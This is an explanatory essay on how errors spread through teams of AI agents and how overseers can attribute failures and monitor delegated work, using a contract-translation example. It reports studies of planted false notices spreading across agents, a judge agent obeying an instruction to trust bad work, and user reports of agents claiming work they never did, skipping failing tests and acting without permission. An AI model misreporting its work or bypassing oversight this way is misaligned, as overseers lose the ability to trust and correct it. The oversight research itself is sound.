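It is much less informative about the size of the damage. REPA's average error in predicting the final change was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. In a wider test on ten subjects, the correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The scoring model also received a note of which error the researchers had meant to inject, with an instruction to ignore the note, so its scores weren't blind. REPA also predicts change, not necessarily harm. If the normal run is wrong,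 a large change could be an improvement.

#### Finding the agent that stopped working

A bad result from one agent usually makes the agents after it look bad as well. To find the source, Yu and colleagues take each agent's decline and subtract the part that the decline of earlier agents would explain:

unexplained decline = own decline − Σ (weight × decline of each earlier agent).

The agent with the largest remainder is the suspect. In an exploratory test with one Qwen model, this method identified a disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent that had changed most. False alarms fell from 23% to 5%.

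The test was fairly easy, though, because the disabled agent was always the one that wrote the first draft, and it returned a notice that no answer was available. A tax specialist that returns a plausible wrong figure would be much harder to find. The method also needs a healthy run of the same question for comparison, which isn't available to methods that search for the cause in the trace of a single failure.

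Knowing where a system is fragile can save money. Giving retrieved documents only to the agent that REPA selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and token use by 16%, compared with no retrieval. Giving the documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens. Doing so was clearly better for only one of the three models, and slightly worse for the largest.

All of these results come from Qwen models answering questions in fixed arrangements. The experiments didn't mix models from different makers, so they can't show whether a more varied team would better resist a shared false input.

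### What an amplification of 17.2 means

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and agents under an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures do not establish that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, or that an orchestrator removes most of the danger.

The researchers tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five ways of organising them and six benchmarks. They kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. The last column below is calculated from their average success rates.

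| Arrangement | Error amplification | Average success | Failures, relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, answers joined at the end | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents debating as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator, with some contact between subagents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Orchestrator only | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a system that always failed would have failed only 1.87 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their amplification figure instead measures the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, which they estimate from the tokens in the traces.

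Even on that definition, the figure of 17.2 for independent agents is hard to interpret. Those agents never exchange messages, and the researchers recorded no coordination failures among them. A separate step joins their answers without comparing them. An error can pass from an agent into the final answer but not to another agent, so the figure is weak evidence about how errors spread through delegation chains.

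The amplification figure also did little to explain performance in the researchers' own regression, which estimates how each factor relates to success when the others stay the same. It had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). It did interact significantly with the success rate of a single agent (p = 0.022), and higher amplification went with worse results where the single agent was already good. But this interaction was not among the three coefficients, out of 19 tested, that remained significant after a correction for testing so many.

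The regression may not have been able to detect much, because the researchers used a single amplification value for each arrangement across all six benchmarks. With only five distinct values, it's very difficult to separate amplification from other differences between the arrangements, such as the number of messages.

The results for particular tasks are more useful. On financial analysis, agents under an orchestrator scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. On Plancraft, a test of planning in the game Minecraft, independent agents scored 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent, a relative loss of 70.0%. Agents under an orchestrator also did worse on Plancraft, scoring about half as much as the single agent.

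The traces suggest why. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings. A single agent making a wall in Minecraft looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. The team under an orchestrator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory. The budget was fixed, so each message about these subtasks left less for making the wall.

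The best-supported finding in the paper is that teams of agents add little once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is consistent with how delegation works, since a good agent leaves few errors for others to fix, while each handover can still introduce new ones.

### Do later agents repair errors or make them worse?

The simple calculation assumes that one error ruins the answer, but a later agent might notice the error. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed individual claims through 500 chains of two or three agents. Each agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written, then produced its own version. The prompts covered ten subjects, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire.

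Each answer received a hallucination score from 0 to 1, which rises with the share of claims that are false or lack support. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. But factual accuracy, measured by comparing the claims with reference facts, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Matching claims between one agent's answer and the next helps to explain how both could fall.

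| What happened to a claim at a handover | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still false | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| True, but distorted or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed into something else | 1.6% |

Later agents repaired errors much more often than they made them worse. But deleting a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score as much as correcting it, even though the reader may have needed the claim. If an agent dropped the sentence about *valor líquido* from the memo because it couldn't confirm the meaning, the memo's hallucination score would fall, but the head of purchasing would never learn that the meaning was in doubt. From the first handover to the second, the share of claims made worse fell from 8.9% to 5.6%, while deletions and damage to true claims both became slightly more common.

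It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from having a chain. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's matches the average for third agents, so in the main runs GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama always went last. Some of the fall in scores could be due to the difference between the two models.

A further test varied the order of the models. The final score was about 0.33 when GPT-5.3 went last, compared with 0.42 when it went first, so seeing earlier drafts seems to have helped it. When Llama went last, the score was about 0.27. Accuracy was 0.79 with GPT-5.3 last and 0.77 with Llama last, so the loss of accuracy may also be due more to Llama than to the length of the chain. An overseer should choose the final agent carefully, since it is the last one that can remove claims, whether false or true.

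Retrieving documents worked better than adding agents for factual accuracy. A single agent with retrieved documents scored about 0.80 to 0.82, higher than the three-agent chain, but its hallucination score was also higher.

#### A claim that nobody can check

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *From Spark to Fire*. They tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. They gave the first agent instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, and counted how many agents came to rely on the notice. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, including in some teams with a reviewer.

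The two results are compatible if agents correct errors mainly when they have an independent way to recognize them. All three of Jamshidi and colleagues' models had presumably learned about DNA in training, but no model learns in training where a particular project keeps its data, so later agents had nothing to check the notice against. This explanation is an inference from two different experiments, but it also fits the large losses that Yu and colleagues found when every agent received the same falsehood. The fee clause in the supplier's contract is more like the notice than the DNA example. An agent may know what *valor líquido* usually means, but it can learn what this contract says only from the contract or from another agent.

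Repetition makes matters worse. In Xie and colleagues' mathematical model, an agent that receives the false claim from n others in one round adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ,

where β is the chance that a single message persuades it. For teams in which everyone messages everyone, they estimated β at 0.37. One message then persuades an agent 37% of the time, and three persuade it 75% of the time, even if all three senders got the claim from the same place. An agent that counted sources instead of messages would treat them as one.

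How far an error spreads depends heavily on which agent makes it first. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks in which all messages go through a central agent, as they do through an orchestrator. An error planted in the central agent reached every agent in both frameworks, while an error planted in one worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The central agent therefore protects the others from most mistakes by a single worker, but nothing protects them from its own mistakes, so if an orchestrator misreads the request, every specialist starts from that misreading.

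They also argue that late corrections are harder. When they intervened at the second message, the team had produced 1.0 rounds of work based on the error, compared with 3.9 at the sixth. This shows that a later correction leaves more work to fix, which is true almost by definition, but not that agents had become more reluctant to change their minds.

### Checking messages between agents

An overseer could check the messages that agents send each other. Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between agents, breaks each message into separate claims, and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program blocks the message and sends it back with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.

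The remaining claims are difficult because the record neither supports nor contradicts them. The program has three settings for handling them. The fastest labels them as unconfirmed and passes them on. The middle setting looks up evidence only for claims from influential agents, such as those that combine results. The strict setting looks up evidence for every remaining claim.

The researchers tested the program with planted false claims, some phrased as company policy or an urgent security notice. A run counted as contained if the false claim didn't reach the final result.

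| | Runs contained | Runs with a usable result and no false claim | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Message check, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Message check, middle | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Message check, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The fast setting gives most of the benefit. Strict checking uses almost three times as many tokens for five more points, though that might be worthwhile for a contract. Two existing safeguards that the researchers adapted for comparison contained 79% and 76% of runs, but produced a usable result in only 11% and 16%. A checker can keep false claims out by blocking nearly everything, so an overseer should measure how much good work it lets through as well as how many errors it stops.

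Detecting an error is of little use if the message still goes through. When the program could not block messages, 3.1% of runs were contained, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and the runs used nearly five times as many tokens. Splitting messages into claims also seems to matter. When the program checked whole messages, it contained about 40% of runs, although this figure varied a lot from run to run. A checker that gives one verdict per message can presumably miss a false sentence in a long message that is mostly true.

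These results depend on the program having something to check claims against. The researchers built its knowledge base themselves, and they knew which claims were false because they had planted them. For the supplier's contract, the program could confirm the fee and the supplier's address from the text, but probably not the meaning of *valor líquido*, whatever the setting. On the fast setting, it would at least label that meaning as unconfirmed, which an ordinary summary would not do. The head of purchasing would see the label only if the orchestrator kept it when writing the memo.

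### Instructions lose meaning too

Errors in results travel up the chain towards the overseer, while each agent that delegates has to reword the overseer's instructions as it passes them down. Kim and colleagues describe this as an unavoidable drawback of using several agents, because each agent has to fit what it knows about the whole task into the messages it sends to others.

Suppose the head of purchasing asks what the licence will cost in its first year, and mentions that the firm's Irish subsidiary will pay. The orchestrator asks the tax specialist to work out the tax on the first year's fee when the Irish subsidiary pays a Brazilian supplier. The specialist starts a helper to find the withholding rate on software fees paid to Brazil, but doesn't mention the Irish subsidiary. The helper assumes the payer is in the firm's home country and returns the correct rate for that country. The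 memo is therefore wrong, even though every agent did what it was asked.

A small loss at each step adds up quickly. If each rewriting keeps a given condition 90% of the time, the condition has a 73% chance of surviving three rewritings, the number that an instruction can go through with Anthropic's default limit of three layers below the main agent. If the request contained five such conditions and agents dropped them independently, all five would reach the bottom only

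0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21%

of the time. The 90% is an assumption. Some conditions are easier to lose than others, and "the Irish subsidiary will pay" is a likely casualty because it sounds like background.

Kim and colleagues found that agents under an orchestrator failed to use facts already established in the task in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 24.1% for independent ones. So keeping everything in one agent's context doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it, and an orchestrator that collects and restates the important facts can help. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8% of cases under an orchestrator, but in 12.4% when subagents could also contact one another. These teams had only one layer of subagents, so the figures don't cover what happens to an instruction that is rewritten several times.

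A lost instruction is harder to catch than a wrong fact. If a checker compares the helper's answer with the instruction the helper received, the two will match, and retrying will produce the same answer. To catch the omission, the checker needs the original request. Xie and colleagues' program can catch some of these errors because it checks claims about what the task requires against its confirmed record, just as it checks claims about the world.

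A simpler precaution would be to send a short list of fixed conditions down the chain word for word, alongside the instruction each agent writes. The list should be short because Ruan and colleagues' subagents did no better with the orchestrator's whole context than with the instruction alone. For the licence, it might include who pays, where the supplier is based, and the fact that nobody has yet settled whether the fee is net of tax. The helper looking up the rate would then know about the Irish subsidiary even if the tax specialist hadn't mentioned it.

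## Can the agent that caused a failure be identified?

Suppose the firm signs the contract expecting to pay €100,000 in the first year, and the bill comes to €117,647. The head of purchasing wants to know which agent to replace. She still has the trace, which comes down to five steps:

1. The orchestrator asked the translator for an English version that kept the clause numbers.
2. The translator rendered *valor líquido* as "net of discounts".
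3. The orchestrator sent the tax specialist the English fee clause without the Portuguese.
4. The tax specialist calculated that the firm should withhold €15,000 of the €100,000.
5. The orchestrator put this in the memo without checking it against the contract.

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a failed result. The wrong figure first appears at step 4, but the tax specialist made no mistake with the clause it received, which was the wrong one. The memo could have looked much the same if the specialist had received the right clause and used a wrong rate.

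### Three meanings of "the cause"

The first error in this trace is the translation. The last chance to catch it came at step 5, when the orchestrator had both the contract and the tax figure. But "the cause" can also mean any change that would have prevented the failure, and there were several possible here. The orchestrator could have asked the translator to flag any term with two meanings, or sent the tax specialist the Portuguese clause as well. Not taking these precautions was hardly an error at the time.

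Researchers have built tests on different definitions of what caused a failure. In Who&When, a dataset released in 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues label the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. In this trace, that step is probably the translation. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was explicitly assigned to check, they blame the missed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. The orchestrator is at fault under that rule if checking was its assigned job.

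A single correction may also not be enough. If the tax specialist had also used a wrong rate, fixing only the translation or only the rate would still leave the memo wrong. Neither step would count as the cause under the Who&When rule, although both agents made a mistake that mattered.

### Sorting failures into types

A less ambitious approach is to identify the type of failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven frameworks for building agent teams and identified 14 types, which they group into faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. The types include losing the conversation history, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input.

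After three rounds of refining the definitions together, the annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On systems they hadn't used to develop the list, kappa was 0.79. A language model applying the list to traces reached 0.77 against the human labels, which the researchers considered good enough to use it to label more than 1,600 traces.

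This agreement is about the type of failure, not which step caused it. Two annotators could both mark the contract run as "incomplete checking" and still disagree about which agent should have checked. Finding a checking failure in a failed run also doesn't show that it caused the failure, because Cemri and colleagues found that checking failures were common in successful runs too.

The list also fits some systems better than others, because it came from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private information and finds failures with no counterpart among the list's 14, such as choosing an agent because of the wording of its description or never discovering one that had the needed ability.

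### Naming the agent and the step

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, with expert labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. When its creators tested attribution methods on it, the best scores were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, partly because methods have improved and the test had a serious flaw. Its traces include the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the cases, nobody could reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone.

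The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs with complete traces, including each agent's instructions and input. An AI agent that could search those traces identified the agent that caused the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step that caused it in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it identified the right step in 17%.

Later methods have done better on other collections of runs. *ASCon* (2026) describes a trained model that scored 81.6% for identifying the agent at fault and 63.9% for identifying the step, on faults in coding, mathematics and agent tasks. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reorganises the trace into a graph that shows which pieces of work influenced others, much as engineers' monitoring tools do.

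| | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best scores in the original study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, correct answer to the task known | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, correct answer unknown | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs*, raw log | not given | 46.4% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs*, graph | not given | 55.2% |
| *ASCon* | 81.6% | 63.9% |

The rows can't be read as steady improvement, because the runs and the definitions of the step that caused the failure differ. Even the best method in the table identifies the wrong agent nearly one time in five. That may be good enough to tell the head of purchasing where to start reading, but it is a poor basis for replacing a specialist. Of the two TraceElephant rows, the one with the lower scores applies to her, because she doesn't know the right total until the bill arrives.

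Attributing a failure seems to be hard largely because several agents are involved. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its tests because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum.

Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step, and a program can do it fairly well without following the work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a simple program that looked for error messages, repeated text and drift away from the task. On the 58 Who&When runs from hand-built teams, it found the right step as often as GPT-4o (17.2%) and named the right agent more often (65.5% against 50%). On the other 126 runs, from automatically assembled teams, GPT-4o was clearly better at finding the step. The simple program would have very little to detect when an error produces no error message, as with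 "net of discounts".

### Planting the fault

Researchers can avoid disputes over what caused a failure by causing it themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, replays a successful run up to some point, inserts one error and lets the run continue. It keeps only the runs that then fail, and has collected 12,326 of them. Earlier, *AgenTracer* used replay and planted faults to label training data for a small model, which beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

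The drawback is that each run contains only one deliberate error. The contract memo went wrong because of a bad translation, an instruction with too little detail and a missing check. A method trained on single planted errors may be too likely to attribute such a failure to one agent.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 types of fault to find out which ones agent teams survive. They didn't test attribution, but their results show how much an error's importance depends on what happens after it. Their robustness score is

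tasks still solved with the fault / tasks solved without it.

MetaGPT, one of the systems tested, writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. Another, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables and has a judge agent that can send work back. The table shows both systems' scores with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | over 89% |
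| An agent with two conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| A contradictory or vague request from the user | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An agent told to trust another's output | as low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

The two systems did different tasks, so design doesn't explain the whole gap between them. But the same kind of bad plan that often ruined MetaGPT's work usually did no lasting harm when a judge could send it back. Whether a mistake causes a failure therefore depends partly on what later agents do.

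The last row shows how easily an overseer could blame the wrong agent. In Table-Critic, Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the agent that writes the answers, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 obeyed and approved the bad work. DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, did much better because it often disobeyed. An overseer who saw only the outputs would probably think GPT-5 was a careless judge. They would need a trace that includes the judge's instructions to see that it had been told to trust the other agent.

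### When the experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have several defensible causes. Three experts separately read 289 failed runs and marked every step they judged to have contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one.

Some of this is real disagreement about how the agents should have worked. An expert who thinks an agent should have searched the web first will object if it starts by writing code, while another expert will consider that fine. But the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict reader and a lenient one would disagree even if they agreed on the main cause of the failure. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had to choose one agent and one step, agreed more closely. Their first-round scores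 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa, were 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

In et al. conclude that models had seemed bad at attribution mainly because the tests accepted only one answer. They compared models' rankings of suspicious steps with experts' rankings, using a score (nDCG) that rewards putting the most widely agreed steps first. On runs from hand-built teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, against 0.13 for random rankings. On shorter runs from automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79 against 0.31. Models are much better than chance, but their rankings on long runs are far from the experts', so single-answer labels can't fully explain their poor results.

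Asking several models from different makers raised the score on the longer runs to as much as 0.50. Having experts review the runs instead is slow. Each expert needed about half an hour per run for runs that averaged 33 steps, and a contract job with several layers of subagents could have hundreds of steps.

### What the trace leaves out

All of these methods need evidence that the overseer may not have. The tax office could take years to object to a calculation, and Claude Code's default settings would have deleted the traces long before then. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal, so a failure may go unnoticed. It also notes that AI judges given the same material disagreed about what had gone wrong.

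Agents' own messages are not always reliable evidence. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), users report that agents misrepresent the actions they took. If the tax specialist writes that it looked up the Brazilian rate, an overseer can't confirm this from the message alone but can check the log of its tool calls, as long as the software wrote that log and not the agent.

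A specialist that belongs to another company may return only an answer. The overseer can then compare the specialist's input with its output, but can't locate the error inside the specialist. *AgentWebBench* (2026) uses a rule suited to this situation. In its search tasks, one agent looks for documents by contacting other agents that hold them. *AgentWebBench* attributes a failure to the searching agent if it never contacted an agent that holds a correct document, and otherwise to the agents it contacted.

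For the supplier contract, a similar rule would distinguish choosing the wrong translator from getting a bad translation from the right one. The rule is crude, because an orchestrator that chose the right translator but gave it a poor instruction would escape blame. Applying it also requires knowing which specialist could have done the job, and an orchestrator's directory is often wrong about that.

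### Does rerunning the work settle it?

The head of purchasing could have the job run again from step 2, with a correct translation, to see whether the memo comes out right. Researchers often define the cause of a failure by such an experiment but don't run it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, had two AI coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found only one paper that restored a saved state midway through a run and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

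Chen and colleagues let their attribution agent rerun the system from the suspected step, which raised its step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. It identified the correct step in 73 runs instead of 67. When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, it gained only three runs. Reruns helped less than access to the agents' inputs did.

A rerun may also not start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. They differed because the saved states left out the position of the random-number generator. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

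The experiment shows that reruns can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. It doesn't show that faulty reruns lead to wrong conclusions, because it involved no language model and the final result was the same in every case. An exact rerun may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers.

Correcting one step in a rerun can also create a situation that would never have arisen if the agent had done that step correctly. Suppose the translator saved its English version in a shared folder. If the rerun corrects the translator's message but not the saved file, the tax specialist will find two translations that contradict each other. The rerun can show what a correct translation would have changed only if it starts before the translator saved the file or corrects the file as well.

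Because models' output varies, a single rerun proves little. The memo might have come out right the second time even with the bad translation, if the tax specialist had happened to question it. The overseer can instead compare many reruns of each kind. Suppose the memo is wrong in 60 of 100 reruns with the original translation and in 20 of 100 with a correct one. Then at most 20 of the 60 failures would have happened anyway, and at least

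(60 − 20) / 60 ≈ 67%

of them depended on the translation. If the real run was typical of those failures, there is at least a two-thirds chance that a correct translation would have saved it. With only 20 reruns of each kind, the same 40-point difference would be much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 68 points.

She could test step 3 in the same way, by keeping the bad translation but giving the tax specialist the Portuguese clause. If that also cut the failures to 20, the same calculation would show that at least two-thirds of the original failures depended on the orchestrator's omission. The two shares add up to more than 100% because either change would prevent many of the same failures. More reruns would make both figures more precise, but they wouldn't settle whether the translator or the orchestrator was at fault. That depends on which of them had the job of determining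 what *valor líquido* meant, and neither may have been given that job.

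## How can people check work done several delegations away?

The firm has already signed the contract when the bill for €117,647 arrives. To catch the mistake earlier, the head of purchasing would have to check a memo based on the work of agents she never instructed, which started from a text she can't read. She won't have time to check everything, so it matters which failures people tend to miss.

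### Failures that users report

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about AI coding tools and running language models on one's own computer. They looked for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't want or expect. They counted cases where an agent falsely claimed to have fixed a bug, but not cases where it just couldn't fix one.

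The researchers first sorted 120 posts about such failures into categories. They then had GPT-5.1 search larger and larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, which added six categories. The final list, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. A model applied it to all the posts and found 6,623 failures. In a check against human readers, nearly all the failures the model flagged were real, but it missed about a third of the real ones.

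| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running too long, costing too much or stopping too early | 29.0% | The agent keeps working without getting anywhere |
| Not following instructions or the plan | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports work it didn't do |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a drastic step without asking |
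| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | The agent sounds certain about something it hasn't established |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names |
| Passing the check but missing the point | 1.9% | The agent skips failing tests to make them "pass" |

The most common misrepresentation was reporting actions that never happened, which accounted for 10.3% of the failures. One agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that one of them was unchanged. Starting unnecessary subagents, or giving them too many permissions, accounted for only 0.6%, either because this is rare or because users seldom see it happen.

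The shares show what people post about, which is a poor guide to how often each failure happens. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users read short descriptions of failures and said which ones they had met. The ranking of categories in their answers barely correlated with the ranking on Reddit (0.03). The failures these users had recalled before reading the descriptions were no better a guide. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, but none of the 73 had brought it up themselves. Overseers will probably learn more about what goes wrong by asking staff about specific failures than by waiting for complaints.

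Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). These included bypassing a security control, acting without permission and misreporting completed work. The ratings are opinions, since nobody tested whether participants could detect the failures, and each category had at most 17 raters. But the survey may well understate the problem, because people can report only the failures they noticed. For example, someone who signed a contract because of an incorrect memo would say that everything went well if the bill hadn't arrived yet.

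Users' most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions, but when an agent had misreported its work, they more often checked it by hand. One participant now reads the exact changes to the code before saving them, instead of trusting the agent's summary. Programmers have tools that list every change, but the head of purchasing doesn't. A raw trace is hard to read because it records events in order without showing which part of the task they belong to.

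Mittal and colleagues suggest that software should preview the work before it starts, organise the agent's actions by goal while the agent runs, and afterwards show evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as screenshots. For the contract, a useful display might put the Portuguese fee clause, its translation and the tax calculation side by side. She still couldn't tell which reading of *valor líquido* was right, but she could see that €100,000 depended on the answer and ask someone who knows.

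### Asking the machine and voicing a doubt

Noticing a problem helps only if someone then speaks up. *Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses treating a simulated patient in 45 teams of four. The AI was a ventilator that automatically adjusts a patient's breathing support. Observers recorded each time someone looked up information on the ventilator or asked a colleague for information, and whether the next thing they recorded was a new idea about the diagnosis or a doubt about what the team was doing.

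The table gives z-values. A value above about 2 means the second behaviour followed the first more often than chance would predict, and a value below about −2 means it did so less often.

| | Better-performing teams | Worse-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the AI, then proposed a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulted the AI, then voiced a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asked a colleague, then proposed a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
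| Asked a colleague, then voiced a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The better teams differed in what they did after consulting the ventilator, but not significantly in how often they consulted it. By a rough calculation, the difference is well beyond chance for doubts but not for diagnoses. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to contradict a colleague when the information comes from a machine, because they risk less embarrassment. The study can't show that consulting the AI caused the doubts, or that the doubts improved the treatment. The results for colleagues may also have an ordinary explanation, such as one question leading straight to another.

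The staff could also check the ventilator's readings against the patient's condition. In one example, a team member rejected a diagnosis because the ventilator showed shallow breaths and the right lung didn't sound clear through a stethoscope. The head of purchasing has only the memo. Unless she gets a second reading of the contract, she has little basis for doubt, however willing she is to voice it.

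### How many agents can one person supervise?

In management research, the span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind apply the idea to AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They consider it crucial to establish how many agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They don't give a number, and they expect it to depend on the task, how serious a mistake would be and how reliable the agents are.

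Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit. If an agent takes T minutes to produce a result, the overseer needs c minutes to check one, and she checks a share s of them, she can keep up with at most

N = T / (c × s)

agents. The experts who diagnosed failed runs for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* needed about half an hour for each. If the head of purchasing needs that long to check a result, and an agent produces one every half hour, she can fully supervise one agent. If she checks one result in ten, she can cover ten agents, but nine-tenths of their work goes unread. Twenty subagents running at once, the default limit in Anthropic's toolkit, would produce ten hours of reading every half hour.

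The limit also falls as agents get faster. If they take 15 minutes instead of 30, she can supervise half as many, unless checking speeds up too. The formula also doesn't account for fatigue, so the actual limit is presumably lower.

### Dividing work into parts that someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework for designing delegation so that less of it needs this kind of reading, but they report no experiments with it.

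The approach starts with a rule called contract-first decomposition, under which an agent may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complicated to verify, the agent must keep dividing the task until each part can be verified with an available check, such as a software test or a formal proof. Very short, low-stakes tasks can skip this process because checking them would cost more than the work is worth.

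"Are the terms acceptable?" clearly fails the test. The orchestrator could divide it into smaller questions, such as what fee the contract states, what *valor líquido* means in the fee clause, which withholding rate applies and what the total comes to. A program can check the arithmetic. A person can find the number 100,000 in a Portuguese text without knowing Portuguese, and can compare the rate with an official table. But the meaning of *valor líquido* is already a small question, and dividing it further doesn't make it easier to verify. The framework lets the orchestrator assign some parts to people, so a Brazilian lawyer could settle the meaning in a few minutes if the orchestrator identifies this as the part it can't check.

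The final answer can also be wrong when every part is correct, as happened when Lean accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem. If nobody assigns the question of who will pay the fee, every part can pass its check and the memo can still leave out the Irish subsidiary. Somebody has to compare the list of parts with the original request.

#### Five choices about monitoring

The framework describes monitoring along five dimensions, each with a lighter and a more intensive option.

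| | Lighter | More intensive |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Check the final result | Follow the intermediate steps |
| Observability | Infer progress from effects, such as new files | Get status reports from the agent |
| Transparency | See only inputs and outputs | See the reasoning, decisions and memory |
| Privacy | The agent reveals all its data | The agent proves a result without revealing the data |
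| Topology | Monitor only the next agent in the chain | Rely on signed reports about agents further down |

For the contract, following the intermediate steps might reveal that the translator considered two readings and dropped one. Seeing the translator's reasoning might help too, although Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. Closer monitoring also produces more to read, which worsens the overseer's shortage of time unless another agent does some of the reading.

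The privacy option relies on cryptography, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the tax specialist prove that it ran the agreed calculation on the firm's confidential figures without revealing them. The proof would confirm that 15% of €100,000 is €15,000, but not that this was the right calculation to run.

#### Permissions and irreversible steps

An agent that delegates should pass on only the permissions that the subtask needs. The tax specialist might be allowed to read the fee clause and the database of rates, but not to send email or make payments. If it starts a helper to look up the rate, the helper gets access only to the database. The framework also limits which permissions each agent may grant, and withdraws access along the whole chain if an agent behaves suspiciously.

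This limits the damage that a mistaken or hijacked agent can do. It doesn't improve the agent's answers, and it may make them worse if the rule covers information as well as actions. A helper that can read only the database won't find out that the Irish subsidiary is paying. An overseer can be strict about actions, such as payments, and share facts that aren't confidential more freely.

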